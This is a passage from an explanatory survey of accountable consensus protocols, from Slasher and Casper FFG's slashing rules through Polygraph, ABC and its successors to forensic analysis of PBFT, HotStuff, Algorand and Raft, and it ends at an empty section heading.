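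Slasher therefore chooses the signers of each block from a lottery held 2,000 blocks earlier, or about 17 hours at the planned speed. The branches would almost certainly have split after the lottery, so the same signers win on both. The signer's reward stays locked for up to 1,000 more blocks. If during that time anyone publishes the signer's signatures on two different blocks at the same height in the chain, the signer loses the reward and the informer receives 33% of it. Punishing double signers was an older idea, which Mizrahi (2014), in *Proof-of-Stake branch?*, recalled suggesting when PPCoin came out.

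A double signer under Slasher loses only the reward, which does little to deter someone who can gain more by reversing a payment. In *Vitalik's Casper Tweet Storm*, a 2018 history of this research, Buterin calls Slasher's penalties "very small".

### Locking up the money first

The remedy was to take a deposit in advance and pay the reward as interest on it. In *The History of Casper*, Zamfir (2016) calculates that if the reward is *X* and the interest rate is *r*, the deposit is about *X*/*r*. At 5% interest, a participant who earns 1 coin has 20 coins locked up, so a cheater loses 20 times as much as under Slasher. Zamfir, who worked on Ethereum with Buterin, became convinced of the idea in September 2014 and later learned that Jae Kwon, Dominic Williams and Nick Williamson had each found it independently. He considered the nothing-at-stake problem solved. Adler, in *Slashing is Not Required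 to Solve Nothing-at-Stake*, accepts that slashing can solve it but argues that another mechanism could give the same guarantees.

*Tendermint* (Kwon, 2014) combined deposits with Byzantine agreement. Participants lock up coins and receive voting power in proportion. A block becomes final when participants with at least two thirds of the voting power sign commit votes for it. Participants can ask for their coins back at any time, but the coins stay locked for a further "unbonding period". If a participant signs commit votes for two blocks at the same height, anyone with both signatures can submit them in a transaction that destroys that participant's deposit.

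Suppose each of the ten participants in the running example deposits 10 coins. In the fork described earlier, participants 4 to 7 voted for both A and B, so they would lose 40 of the 100 coins. That is the smallest possible loss for a fork of this kind. By the same overlap count as before, two groups that each hold two thirds of the deposits share at least one third, which here means at least four participants.

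Deposits also stop a party from gaining voting power by adding names. One party can still pose as participants 4, 5, 6 and 7, but it must deposit 40 coins, which would give it the same voting power under one name. If it loses them, it needs another 40 to return with the same power. Exclusion alone could not deter a participant who stood to gain 60 from cheating, because future membership was worth less than that. A deposit of more than 60 could, provided the group can seize it.

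A deposit costs honest newcomers less than an entry fee because they get it back when they leave. Until then they lose only the use of the money, but someone without money to lock up still cannot take part.

Kwon's calculation assumes that an honest participant never signs two commit votes at the same height. Later versions of Tendermint dropped the separate commit vote. A block now becomes final through votes that honest participants may change between rounds, so culprits can fork the record across two rounds without their signed votes alone proving guilt. Taheri-Boshrooyeh and Hassanzadeh-Nazarabadi explain that a participant may change its vote after seeing enough support for the new block, and the vote alone doesn't show whether it saw that support.

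### Votes that name their starting point

Buterin and Griffith dealt with this problem in *Casper the Friendly Finality Gadget* (2017) by putting more information into each vote. Their protocol, Casper FFG, decides which blocks are final. It runs on top of a separate mechanism that produces the blocks, which at first was to be Ethereum's proof-of-work mining. Several blocks can have the same parent, so the blocks form a tree. To keep the number of votes manageable, participants vote only on every hundredth block, called a checkpoint. The first checkpoint, the root, has height 0, the next one on each branch has height 1, and so on.

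Each vote names a source checkpoint, a target checkpoint further along the same branch, and the heights of both. For instance, the vote R→A1 has the root R as its source and A1 as its target. If participants holding at least two thirds of the deposits sign the same vote, it becomes a supermajority link. With ten equal deposits, that takes seven participants.

A checkpoint is *justified* if it is the root or if a supermajority link leads to it from another justified checkpoint. A justified checkpoint becomes *final* when a supermajority link leads from it to its direct child, the checkpoint one step higher. Links may skip heights so that the group can continue after a failed vote, but such a link does not make its source final.

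The two stages are needed because a participant who sees that A1 is justified cannot be sure that the others have seen it too. As eth2book.info's *Casper FFG* explains, a participant who votes for A1 as a target commits to it only if enough others do the same. If they don't, the participant may switch to another branch. A participant who uses A1 as a source declares that A1 has received that support and commits to it unconditionally.

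Casper needs only two rules to enforce these commitments. A participant who breaks either one loses the whole deposit.

1. A participant must not sign two different votes with the same target height.
2. A participant must not sign one vote that surrounds another. If the votes are *s*₁→*t*₁ and *s*₂→*t*₂, and h stands for height, the forbidden pattern is h(*s*₁) < h(*s*₂) < h(*t*₂) < h(*t*₁).

An earlier version had four rules, some of which depended on whether a checkpoint was already justified. Buterin and Griffith dropped those rules so that a violation would not depend on the state of the chain. Anyone can now prove guilt from two signed votes, without knowing which other messages the participant had received.

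### Two ways to fork ten participants

Suppose the tree splits after the root into two branches, one with checkpoints A1, A2 and so on, and the other with B1, B2 and so on. The network has again separated participants 1 to 3 from participants 8 to 10, but participants 4 to 7 can reach both sides.

In the simplest attack, participants 1 to 7 sign R→A1 and then A1→A2, which makes A1 final. Participants 4 to 10 sign R→B1 and then B1→B2, which makes B1 final. The four culprits, participants 4 to 7, have signed both R→A1 and R→B1. Both votes have a target at height 1, so signing both breaks the first rule.

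The culprits might try to avoid this by never using the same target height twice. They could let the right-hand side skip heights 1 and 2:

| Vote | Signed by participants | Source height | Target height |
|---|---|---|---|
| R→A1 | 1 to 7 | 0 | 1 |
| A1→A2 | 1 to 7 | 1 | 2 |
| R→B3 | 4 to 10 | 0 | 3 |
| B3→B4 | 4 to 10 | 3 | 4 |

A1 and B3 are now both final, and the four target heights are all different. But the culprits broke the second rule by signing both R→B3 and A1→A2, because the first vote runs from height 0 to 3 and surrounds the second, which runs from 1 to 2. Signing A1→A2 committed them to A1, yet their vote for B3 starts from R, which is below A1. They cannot hide this by naming A1 as the source for B3, because A1 is on a different branch and the vote would be invalid. Participants 8, 9 and 10 signed only the last two votes and broke no rule.

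### Why every fork breaks a rule

Accountable safety, Buterin and Griffith's main result, means that two conflicting checkpoints cannot both become final unless participants with at least a third of the deposits break one of the two rules. Checkpoints conflict if they lie on different branches, so that neither is an ancestor of the other.

Any two supermajority links share signers who hold at least a third of the deposits. The proof therefore only has to show that every fork contains two supermajority links that the same participant may not sign.

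Let *a* and *b* be conflicting final checkpoints, with *a* no higher than *b*. Since *a* is final, there is a supermajority link from *a* to its direct child, *a*′, which is one step higher. Neither *a* nor *b* can be the root, because the root is an ancestor of every other checkpoint.

If *a* and *b* have the same height, the supermajority links that justified them have the same target height, so everyone who signed both links has broken the first rule.

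If *b* is higher, the path of supermajority links from the root to *b* cannot pass through *a* or *a*′, since *a* would then be an ancestor of *b*. If the path includes a different checkpoint at the height of *a* or *a*′, two links again have the same target height, and those who signed both have broken the first rule.

In the only remaining case, the path stops at neither height. It starts below *a* and ends above *a*′, so one of its links must have a source lower than *a* and a target higher than *a*′. That link surrounds the link from *a* to *a*′, so everyone who signed both links has broken the second rule.

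The last step works only because *a*′ is exactly one step above *a*. Suppose a link from A1 to A4 could make A1 final. The other branch could then use the links R→B2, B2→B5 and B5→B6. That path would include a checkpoint at height 2, between the heights of A1 and A4, and no link would surround another. The record would fork even though nobody had broken either rule.

Buterin and Griffith show that these rules always leave honest participants a vote they are allowed to cast, as long as honest participants hold two thirds of the deposits and new blocks keep appearing. Honest participants can vote from the highest justified checkpoint to a new target higher than any target anyone has voted for. That vote cannot repeat a target height, and it cannot surround an earlier honest vote because none has a higher source. Honest participants can then make the new checkpoint final by voting for its direct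 child. Buterin and Griffith call this property plausible liveness because progress is always possible but not guaranteed.

The safety proof also assumes that the group and its deposits are fixed. If the membership changed completely, the quorums behind two final checkpoints might share no members. Casper therefore requires two thirds of the outgoing group and two thirds of the incoming group to sign each link.

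Changes in the size of deposits are harder to handle. Casper gradually drains the deposits of those who don't vote, so that the chain can recover when more than a third of participants go offline. Suppose a long network failure splits ten honest participants into two groups of five, and on each side's chain the absent participants lose 1% of their remaining deposits in every voting period. After 69 periods, the absent deposits have halved, and the five who are present hold two thirds of what is left. Both sides can now make conflicting checkpoints final without anyone breaking a rule. Buterin and Griffith acknowledge this exception, advise each participant to keep whichever final checkpoint it saw first, and leave a proof that covers changing deposits to future work.

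### The price of a fork

If everyone who breaks a rule loses their whole deposit, the theorem implies that a fork costs its culprits at least a third of all deposits. Buterin and Griffith, who call participants "validators", wrote that "security derives from the size of the deposits, not the number of validators". If the ten participants deposited 20 coins each instead of 10, the minimum cost of a fork would rise from 40 coins to 80. Buterin wrote in his history that reversing a final block could cost billions of dollars. Kwon noted that a currency's designers can raise the cost by paying participants more, which attracts larger deposits.

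Buterin and Griffith argue that proof of stake gives "strictly stronger security incentives than proof of work", because designers can set the penalty far above the reward for mining a block. But culprits can gain more than that reward from a fork. If they stand to lose 40 coins but can spend 60 coins twice, they will still profit. Kwon more carefully calls a protocol resistant to such attacks if the penalty is very high compared with the possible gains inside the system and nothing outside the system complicates the comparison.

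Ethereum has since refined the penalty, according to eth2book.info. Participants who break the rules lose their whole deposit if holders of a third of all deposits do so within 36 days, but very little if few others do. A fork therefore costs about as much as in the 2017 design, and an isolated mistake costs much less.

### From proof to payment

The theorem guarantees that two incriminating votes exist for each of the culprits. Turning those votes into a loss takes several further assumptions.

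The deposit must still be locked when the evidence arrives. Participants who once held more than two thirds of the deposits could withdraw their money, then use their old keys to sign a different version of the chain's past. The votes would prove their guilt, but there would be nothing left to seize. This is called a long-range attack. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden proved that proof-of-stake protocols cannot rule it out if they use only cryptography that works equally well long afterwards, such as ordinary signatures. Casper holds deposits for about four months after a participant leaves. It also relies on users to check the chain every month or two and never to give up a checkpoint they have seen become final. Someone who joins later has not seen those checkpoints and must get the chain from a source they trust, as Buterin concedes in his history.

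The safety theorem holds however slow the network is, but Buterin and Griffith's informal argument that culprits will lose their deposits assumes that every message arrives within some known time δ. Deposits must then stay locked for longer than 4δ. If messages take at most six hours, 4δ is one day, so a four-month lock leaves a wide margin. Under partial synchrony, however, messages can be delayed for longer than any lock period chosen in advance.

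Someone must also find the two votes and submit them. One honest observer is enough, and Casper pays a small finder's fee. Double votes are easy to spot, but finding a surround vote may require searching a long history of votes, so Ethereum relies on separate detection services. A large fee would weaken the penalty, because culprits could report themselves from another account before anyone else did. Under Slasher's 33% fee, they would recover a third of the loss.

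Finally, the evidence must enter a record that people continue to use. In the 2017 design, blocking it would have taken a majority of Ethereum's mining power, which the depositors did not necessarily control. In Tendermint, the culprits, participants 4 to 7, vote on the block that would punish them. They can withhold their votes from any block that contains the evidence, and the other six cannot reach a quorum without them. Even if one side of a fork destroys the culprits' deposits, the culprits keep their coins on the other side until it accepts the evidence too.

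Buterin and Griffith expected honest participants to recognize that a chain leaving out such evidence was an attack. The honest minority could then start its own branch, which the market would presumably value above the culprits' chain. They wrote that the exact procedure for recovery "remains an open problem".

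## Consensus that yields proofs of guilt, 2019 to 2026

Casper's two voting rules guarantee that a fork reveals who caused it, but not that the group keeps making blocks final. Ordinary consensus protocols keep reaching decisions while at most three of ten participants lie, but don't guarantee evidence of who lied if a fourth does too. Civit, Gilbert and Gramoli sought both guarantees in *Polygraph*, which they describe as the first accountable consensus protocol. They presented an early version at a workshop in 2019.

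### Accountability in the definition

Let *t* be the largest whole number below a third of the group, which is three for ten participants. A protocol solves accountable Byzantine agreement if it has four properties:

1. Agreement: if at most *t* participants are faulty, all honest participants that decide choose the same value.
2. Validity: if all participants are honest and start with the same value, they can decide only that value.
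3. Termination: if at most *t* participants are faulty, every honest participant eventually decides.
4. Accountability: if two honest participants decide differently, every honest participant eventually holds proofs of guilt against at least *t* + 1 participants.

Ordinary consensus requires agreement, validity and termination. Accountability is a further requirement that applies however many participants lie, even if eight of ten lie and the two honest ones reach different decisions. A checking procedure identifies the guilty participants from the messages a participant has stored. The probability that it names an honest participant must be negligible, even if liars fabricated those messages. The definition doesn't require evidence if the group halts without disagreeing.

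The word "eventually" matters because Civit and colleagues proved that no checking procedure can always name even one culprit before the second of two conflicting decisions. In the one-round fork described at the start, participant 8 sees nothing wrong before it accepts B. A procedure that convicted anyone at that point would also convict someone if all ten participants were honest and 1, 2 and 3 merely had slow connections. The two sides can combine their evidence only once they make contact, however long that takes. A seller who ships goods as soon as a payment looks final may learn of the fork too late.

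### Why stored certificates are not enough

Comparing two certificates is enough to prove guilt when all the votes fall in one round. But Castro and Liskov's protocol, Tendermint and the later HotStuff let honest participants change their votes between rounds. To protect a value that some participants may already have accepted as final, participants tell the leader of each new round which value they last backed, and the leader's proposal must take those reports into account.

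Suppose participants 1 to 7 back A in round 1, and A becomes final for participant 1. At the start of round 2, participants 4 to 7 conceal that they backed A. Participants 8, 9 and 10 truthfully report that they have backed nothing. Participant 4, the new leader, now has seven signed reports that don't mention A, so it can propose B. If B becomes final in a later round, its certificate contains only votes from that round. The lies are in the round 2 reports, which participant 4 can withhold.

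Attaching old reports to new messages may not solve the problem, because several lying leaders in a row can send an honest participant nothing. The participant can't wait for the missing reports before deciding, because the protocol must also work when a few leaders really have crashed. By the time it takes part again, the incriminating reports may be many rounds old.

Civit and colleagues proved that attaching messages from the last *t* − 1 rounds does not make any of the three protocols accountable. After some disagreements, honest participants still could not tell which of two sets of participants was guilty. The number of rounds a sufficient attachment must cover and the number of signatures from each round both grow with the number of participants, *n*, so the attachment's size is at least proportional to κ*n*², where κ reflects the length of a signature. With 100 participants, a single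 message would carry about 2,200 signatures, from 33 rounds of 67 reports each.

This result applies to only one way of adding accountability. Sheng and colleagues obtained evidence from existing protocols by collecting what participants had stored, which works as long as fewer than two thirds of them are lying.

### Estimates that carry their own evidence

Polygraph avoids the long attachments by building on DBFT, a consensus protocol in which nobody has to rely on a leader's account of earlier rounds. In its simplest form, the group chooses between 0 and 1. Each participant holds an estimate, and each round has a default value, which is 1 in odd rounds and 0 in even rounds. With ten participants, a round goes as follows:

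1. Everyone broadcasts their estimate. Participants repeat a value after receiving it from four others and accept it after receiving it from seven.
2. Everyone signs and broadcasts an "echo" of what they have accepted, which may be one value or both. A coordinator, whose role rotates, suggests a value so that the echoes are more likely to match.
3. Everyone waits for seven echoes containing only values they have accepted themselves. If all seven contain just one value, the participant adopts it as its new estimate, and also decides on it if it is the default. If the echoes are mixed, the participant adopts the default.

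Suppose at most three participants lie and participant 1 decides 0 in round 2. Participant 1 then has seven echoes that contain only 0. Any other set of seven echoes shares at least one honest sender with this one, so nobody else can have seven echoes that contain only 1. Every honest participant who finishes the round therefore either decides 0 or adopts 0 as the default.

Polygraph adds a rule that every estimate must come with a justification, called a ledger. If the estimate differs from the previous round's default, the ledger is seven signed echoes from that round, each containing only the estimated value. If it equals the default, the ledger is a copy of one from the round before. Honest participants discard any estimate without a valid ledger, apart from a few at the start, when no earlier ledger exists. A participant who decides also sends everyone a certificate containing the seven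 signed echoes that justify the decision.

Now suppose more than three participants lie. Participant 1 decides 0 in round 2, and participant 8 decides 1 in round 3. Participant 8 can have accepted 1 in round 3 only if a ledger came with that value. Since the default in round 2 was 0, that ledger contains seven signed echoes from round 2 for 1 alone. Participant 1's certificate contains seven signed echoes from the same round for 0 alone, so at least four participants signed both.

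Waiting longer does not help the liars. If participant 8 decides 1 in round 5 or later, it must already have accepted 1 in round 4, along with a ledger from round 3. The default in round 3 was 1, so that ledger is a copy of one from round 2 and conflicts with participant 1's certificate in the same way. Participants never have to attach a long history, because a value can survive a round with the opposite default only if seven participants sign for it.

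PeerReview had to request a suspect's log, and a suspect that never answered remained under suspicion, without proof of guilt. In Polygraph, honest participants who disagree already hold the evidence, because they ignore any estimate that arrives without it.

To choose among more than two values, participants broadcast their proposals, then hold a separate yes-or-no vote on each. They adopt the lowest-numbered proposal that receives a yes. The proposal broadcasts also carry ledgers, so liars cannot spread two versions of the same proposal without leaving evidence.

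The ledgers make messages longer. In the yes-or-no version, communication grows with *n*⁴ instead of *n*³, so doubling the group multiplies it by 16 rather than 8. Civit and colleagues tested the general version in a blockchain on up to 80 rented machines in Europe and the United States. Accountability reduced the number of transactions per second by 10% with 20 machines and by 40% with 80, but the larger system still handled more than 10,000 a second. They attribute the loss to the extra work of signing and checking messages, and to their low-end machines. The test measured throughput, so it doesn't show how quickly honest participants would convict anyone after a fork.

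### One confirmation at the end

Polygraph required changes throughout a particular protocol. Civit, Gilbert and colleagues, in *As easy as ABC*, first published in 2022, showed that a short addition to the end of any consensus protocol is enough. Their construction, ABC, treats the original protocol as a closed box. For ten participants, it works like this:

1. Run the original protocol, but do not treat its result as final.
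2. Sign a confirmation of the result and send it to everyone.
3. Wait for seven matching confirmations, then decide. The seven confirmations form a certificate.
4. Send the certificate to everyone and compare it with the certificates that arrive. Anyone who signed confirmations in two certificates for different values is guilty.

By the same count as before, the two certificates share at least four signers. An honest participant runs the original protocol once and confirms only its result, so all four are liars. In general, a disagreement proves at least *n* − 2*t* participants guilty. If at most three participants lie, the original protocol gives all the honest ones the same result, and their seven or more confirmations are enough for a decision.

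The confirmation step produces evidence even when the original protocol does not. Suppose participants 4 to 7 fork the original protocol by concealing their earlier votes, so that participants 1 to 3 get A and participants 8 to 10 get B. Neither side has decided yet, because each has three honest confirmations for its value and needs four more. Participants 4 to 7 can complete the fork only by confirming both values, which the rules never allow an honest participant to do. If they confirm only A, participants 1 to 3 decide A and participants 8 to 10 wait forever, so there are no conflicting decisions and no proof of guilt.

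If all participants sent full certificates to each other after every decision, communication would grow with *n*³. Ten participants sending seven signatures each to nine others would send 630 signatures. ABC therefore has everyone sign each confirmation twice, once with an ordinary signature and once with a share of a threshold signature. Seven shares combine into a single compact signature, so the participants exchange only 90 of these. The compact signatures show whether two certificates conflict, but not who signed them. The participants send the ordinary signatures, which identify the culprits, only if there is a conflict. The threshold shares can't prove guilt because once more than three participants lie, they may be able to forge an honest participant's share.

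Below the fault threshold, ABC adds two rounds of messages, and the added communication grows with *n*². Only one round delays the decision, since the other just spreads the certificates. For deterministic protocols, this does not change how fast worst-case communication grows, because they already need at least that much. But it loses some of the efficiency that protocols can achieve in good conditions. HotStuff, for example, needs communication proportional only to *n* if nobody is faulty and the network is fast. The estimate assumes that a trusted party creates the threshold keys, or that the group spreads the communication needed to create them over many decisions.

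The number of signed statements needed to spread the evidence after a disagreement grows with the cube of the group's size. Civit and colleagues proved that no accountable consensus protocol can do substantially better when its fault threshold grows in proportion to the group. Honest participants cannot rely on others to pass on the evidence, because those others may be liars. In the ten-participant fork, each of the three participants on the left may have to send at least four signed statements to each of the three on the right, for a total of at least 36. With 100 participants, the total would be about 37,000.

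ABC's simplicity also makes it easier to rule out false convictions. A conviction requires two signed confirmations of different values, and an honest participant signs only one. Formal verification lets a computer check every step of such an argument. Civit and colleagues note in *Scalable Accountable Byzantine Agreement and Beyond* that researchers have formally verified this approach, citing *Compositional Verification of Composite Byzantine Protocols* (Zhao, Pîrlea and colleagues, 2024). Honest participants are still protected only if their keys stay secret, because someone who steals a key can sign the second confirmation and the proof would look the same.

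### Tasks without a common answer

ABC works when all honest participants should reach the same result, but some tasks allow them to reach different ones. In *k*-set agreement, for example, the group may settle on up to *k* different values, so two conflicting certificates need not mean that anyone lied. In *Crime and Punishment in Distributed Byzantine Decision Tasks*, also from 2022, Civit, Gilbert and colleagues looked for a construction that covers any task in which participants start with inputs and produce outputs.

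Besides equivocating, a participant can break the protocol by sending a message without having received the messages that would justify it. This is called an evasion fault. For example, a participant might announce the result of a vote before the votes have arrived.

If a protocol tolerates *t* faults but the outputs of honest participants still break the rules of the task, at least *t* + 1 participants must have sent forbidden messages. Suppose only *t* did, and any other faulty participants merely failed to send messages they should have sent. If they had sent those messages but the network had delayed them until after the outputs appeared, the honest participants would have seen no difference and produced the same outputs. Only *t* participants would then have been faulty, which contradicts the assumption that the protocol tolerates *t* faults. Similar reasoning shows that convicting a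 participant without evidence of a forbidden message risks convicting an honest one whose messages are late.

An evasion fault is harder to prove than equivocation because the message alone does not show what its sender had received. Suppose R should send a message to P, P should then send one to Q, and Q should then send one to S. When S receives Q's message, S doesn't know whether Q has heard from P. Q could attach P's signed message, but S would then need to know whether P had heard from R. P would have to attach R's message so that Q couldn't remove it. The attachments grow with every step, much as the old reports do in leader-based protocols.

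The construction, which Civit and colleagues call τscr, makes evasion faults harmless instead of trying to prove them. Each participant numbers its messages, sends each one to the whole group, and includes everything it has received since its previous message. The recipients replay the sender's program with these inputs. They act on the message only if the program would have sent it and they have already verified the earlier messages it depends on. If the replay doesn't produce the message, they ignore the sender from then on, as if it had crashed.

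A liar can then break the rules of the task only by giving different histories to different participants. To do so, it must sign two different messages with the same number, which together prove its guilt. PeerReview also replayed programs, but only after other machines might have acted on the output. Replaying them first prevents evasion faults from doing damage, but it can multiply communication by a factor that grows with *n*² and is on the order of 100 for ten participants.

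### Committees for very large groups

Even ABC's message traffic becomes a problem for a group the size of Ethereum, which has about a million participants. If each participant sent one message to all the others, the network would have to carry about a trillion messages. Civit and colleagues reduce this traffic in ABC++, a successor to ABC.

A lottery selects a random committee for each decision. Each participant uses its secret key to check privately whether it has won, and winners can prove it to the others. Only committee members send signed confirmations. Participants decide once they have a certificate, which is a set of matching confirmations from about two thirds of the expected committee. If two certificates conflict, about a third of the committee should have signed both.

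Participants then send their certificates to randomly chosen others, who pass on only the first certificate they receive for a given value. Once an honest participant holds two conflicting certificates, it broadcasts them as proof. Each certificate must show that its signers won the lottery. Otherwise, liars could flood the network with conflicting certificates from signers outside the committee, with no signers in common, which would prove no one's guilt.

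In a worked example, 80% of participants are honest in normal operation, the committee has 1,582 members on average, and a decision requires 1,000 signatures. Two conflicting certificates then have at least 101 signers in common, except with a probability of about one in a trillion. With a million participants, the formula implies that each forwards a certificate to about 3,200 others if half are honest, or to about 158,000 if only 1% are. A faster variant exposes a conflict in two rounds, but each participant must contact about 56,000 others even when half are honest.

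The smaller committee also means fewer convictions. After a fork in a group of a million participants, ABC guarantees proof of guilt against at least 333,334 of them, while ABC++ in this example guarantees it against only 101. If all deposits were equal and only convicted participants lost theirs, the minimum cost of a fork would fall from a third of all deposits to about 0.01% of them. Each deposit would have to be about 3,300 times larger to restore the original cost.

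ABC++ also assumes that the attacker cannot take over a participant while a message is on its way to it, whereas ABC works even if the attacker can take over participants instantly. In ABC++, an attacker that could do so might take over each recipient before it passed on the evidence.

The cryptography is fast. On a laptop, checking a certificate with 1,000 signers took about 49 milliseconds. Combining the signatures took 45 milliseconds with a shortcut that tests them together, and 647 milliseconds when the program tested each one separately. These timings exclude sending certificates across a network. With the same committee method, τscr also multiplies communication by a factor below *n*².

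The costs of the four constructions, according to their designers' own analyses, are as follows.

| Construction | What it can make accountable | Communication when faults stay below the threshold | Convictions after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polygraph | DBFT | grows with *n*⁴ instead of *n*³ for yes-or-no decisions; with *n*⁴ either way for other values | at least *t* + 1 |
| ABC | any consensus protocol | adds an amount that grows with *n*² | at least *n* − 2*t* |
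| τscr | consensus and many other tasks | multiplied by up to the order of *n*² | at least *t* + 1 |
| ABC++ | any consensus protocol | adds an amount that grows more slowly than *n*² | about a third of a random committee |

ABC is the natural choice for the group of ten. It works with whatever consensus protocol the group already uses and yields proof of guilt against at least four participants after any fork. ABC++ saves nothing until the group is much larger than the committee ABC++ uses.

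## How many culprits can be named, 2020 to 2026

ABC's extra confirmation step helps only groups that add it, and many groups run protocols that weren't designed to produce evidence. Forensic analysis examines what an existing protocol's messages would prove after a fork. In what they believe is the first systematic study, Sheng and colleagues found that what the messages prove can depend on a single field in a vote, even if that field doesn't affect the protocol's safety or speed.

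They imagine an investigator who sees two conflicting decisions and asks the participants for the messages they have stored. Honest participants hand over everything, while liars can send anything or nothing. Three numbers describe what the investigator can achieve:

- *m* is the largest number of liars with which identification still works.
- *k* is the number of honest participants whose records the investigator needs.
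- *d* is the number of culprits the investigator can then prove guilty.

This standard is looser than that of Civit and colleagues, who wanted the disagreeing participants to be able to prove guilt themselves. Here someone else may hold the evidence, so a protocol can meet this standard without meeting theirs.

### A fork across two rounds

When both decisions fall in the same round, the investigator only has to compare two certificates. Forks that span several rounds, which can happen in Castro and Liskov's protocol, PBFT, are harder to investigate.

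A round of PBFT has two votes. A participant that sees seven first votes for a value locks on that value and casts a second vote. Seven second votes make the value final. If the round fails, the next leader collects seven reports of what participants have locked on and attaches them all to its proposal, which must follow the most recent lock. In the version considered here, participants sign every message.

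The attack described earlier exploits these reports. The votes of participants 1 to 7 make A final in round 1, but participants 4 to 7 then deny having locked on it. Their reports and those of participants 8, 9 and 10 allow participant 4 to propose B in round 2, and participants 4 to 10 make B final.

Nobody has voted for two values in the same round, but the investigator can still find the culprits:

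1. Take the certificate for the earlier decision, which is the seven second votes for A.
2. Find the first later round that adopted a different value, and get the seven reports behind its proposal.
3. List everyone who signed both the certificate and one of the reports.

The list contains participants 4, 5, 6 and 7. Their second votes show that they locked on A in round 1, but in round 2 they reported having no lock. An honest participant could not have done this, because it gives up a lock only for a more recent one. Participant 4 may refuse to hand over the reports, but participants 8, 9 and 10 would not have voted for B without seeing them, so any one of the three can supply them.

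The investigator must use the *first* later round because honest participants can change sides after that. Once B has enough votes in round 2, the rules allow participants 2 and 3 to switch to it and help confirm it in round 3. An investigator who compared the votes from round 3 with those from round 1 would convict these honest participants along with the guilty ones.

The method works with up to six liars. B needs seven votes in round 2, so at least one voter is honest and has kept the reports. Seven liars could cast all the votes for B themselves and show the honest participants only the finished certificate.

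### What a vote has to mention

PBFT also has a faster version that replaces many of the signatures with codes, each computed from a key that the sender and recipient share. The recipient knows it did not compute the code itself, so the sender must have, but it cannot prove this to anyone else because either of them could have done so. Four liars can therefore fork the record within a single round and invent votes from honest participants to hide what they did. Even the records of all six honest participants do not prove anyone guilty.

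HotStuff keeps the signatures but shortens the proposals. The leader attaches only the most recent certificate it knows of, not seven reports. A participant who has locked on A may vote for B only if the proposal cites a certificate newer than that lock. The culprits are those who locked on A and then voted for B although the proposal cited an older certificate. To convict them, the investigator has to show which certificate the proposal cited, and Sheng and colleagues compared three versions of the vote:

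- If the vote includes the round number of the cited certificate, the votes for B are enough, and one honest participant can supply them.
- If it includes only a hash, as in the published protocol, the investigator also needs the proposal that matches the hash. Different honest participants may hold the votes and the proposal, so finding both can take four records.
- If it includes neither, the investigator cannot rule out that the voters saw a newer certificate. At most one culprit can be convicted when there are four liars, and none when there are more.

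Tendermint has a similar weakness. *Bitcoin Staking* (2024) proves that the protocol cannot guarantee the conviction of more than one participant, even if the network is known to be reliable by the time the investigation starts.

VABA is a relative of HotStuff for networks that never have a limit on message delay. Every participant leads its own vote, then the group draws one leader at random and keeps only that leader's result. With round numbers in the votes and a stored proof of each draw, VABA yields as much evidence as the best version of HotStuff.

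No culprits can be named in Algorand. It assumes that messages arrive within a known time, so participants can switch to an empty result when votes are missing. If more than a third of participants are liars, they can send their votes to some honest participants and not to others. Those who receive the votes accept the proposed value, and the others accept the empty result. The liars then claim that they heard nothing from the second group either. An investigator cannot tell whether the liars withheld their votes or the second group is pretending not to have received them.

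For ten participants, the results are as follows.

| Protocol | Most liars (*m*) | Honest records needed (*k*) | Culprits proved guilty (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PBFT with signatures | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| HotStuff, votes include a round number | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| HotStuff, votes include a hash | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| HotStuff, votes include neither | 4 | 6 | 1 |
| VABA | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| PBFT with shared keys | none | all six are not enough | 0 |
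| Algorand | none | all six are not enough | 0 |

LibraBFT, a version of HotStuff built for the Diem cryptocurrency, is better for identifying culprits than any protocol in the table. Its votes contain only a hash, but participants cannot vote on a block until they have the block itself. Anyone who accepts a block therefore holds the whole chain, including the incriminating certificates. One honest participant's record is enough to identify culprits, even with eight liars.

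Adding the round number to HotStuff's votes can also make an honest participant look guilty. Suppose an honest participant locks on A in round 5 and properly switches to B in round 6. In round 7, a lying leader proposes B again but cites a certificate from round 4. HotStuff's original rule allows the participant to vote for B because it is locked on B. But its vote now contains the number 4, so it appears to have ignored its lock on A. Sheng and colleagues prevent this false conviction by requiring the cited round to match the round of the lock, a check that is unnecessary for safety or liveness.

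### Why four is the maximum

Better messages cannot guarantee more than four convictions. Sheng and colleagues proved that a protocol cannot guarantee more than *n* − 2*t* convictions if its fault threshold *t* is less than half of *n* and identification has to work with up to *n* − *t* liars. ABC's guarantee is therefore the best possible.

The limit matters most for protocols that rely on a known bound on delays to tolerate any minority of liars. Suppose seven participants, with a threshold of three, are split into two groups of three and one go-between. The go-between reaches one decision with the first group and a different one with the second, and neither group hears from the other. Either group could be colluding with the go-between and only pretending to have heard nothing, so the investigator can convict only the go-between. With ten participants and a threshold of four, a protocol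 could guarantee at most two convictions. A higher threshold makes forks harder to cause but leaves fewer culprits to punish when one happens.

The overlap also proves guilt only if honest participants remember how they voted. In *When Can Stateless Recovery Defeat Byzantine Quorum Safety?*, Mallick and Chebolu (2026) consider an honest participant that crashes, loses its memory and votes again. In a group of ten, three liars and one such participant can complete two conflicting certificates. The overlap is then exactly those four, and the honest participant's two signatures look no different from the liars'.

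### Protocols that expect only crashes

Many company databases run on Raft or Paxos, which assume that machines may crash but otherwise follow the protocol. A single machine that breaks the protocol can fork the records. In a group of five, where three votes are enough, a misbehaving leader can send one entry to two followers and a different entry to the other two, then use its own vote to complete a majority on each side. A misbehaving follower can also cause a fork by helping to make an entry final and then voting for a new leader that lacks the entry and replaces it with another.

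Replacing such a protocol can be impractical for an organisation that has built its systems around it. *CFT-Forensics* (Tang, Sheng and colleagues, 2024) instead adds enough signatures to expose both attacks. The leader signs each entry together with a hash of everything before it. Followers sign the entries they store, and signatures from a majority of nodes form a commitment certificate. Voters sign their votes for a new leader along with a description of the candidate's last entry, and signed votes from a majority of nodes form a leader certificate.

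If two conflicting entries are from the same leader's term, that leader's signatures on both prove its guilt. If they are from different terms, an auditor compares the commitment certificate for the first entry with the certificates of later leaders. Any node that stored the entry and then voted for a candidate with an out-of-date log broke the protocol. The method guarantees only that at least one culprit will be identified, because a single dishonest node can cause the fork.

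PeerReview could also expose these liars, but it would have to log every message. Tang and colleagues' analysis found that CFT-Forensics adds 58% less communication than PeerReview when copying entries, even if PeerReview runs without its witnesses. In a test on four machines, Raft with the added signatures reached 88% of its usual peak throughput, and requests took 44 milliseconds longer. In a wide-area test of software for a central bank's digital currency, throughput fell by about 2% and delay rose by about 14%.

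### Blaming those who stay silent

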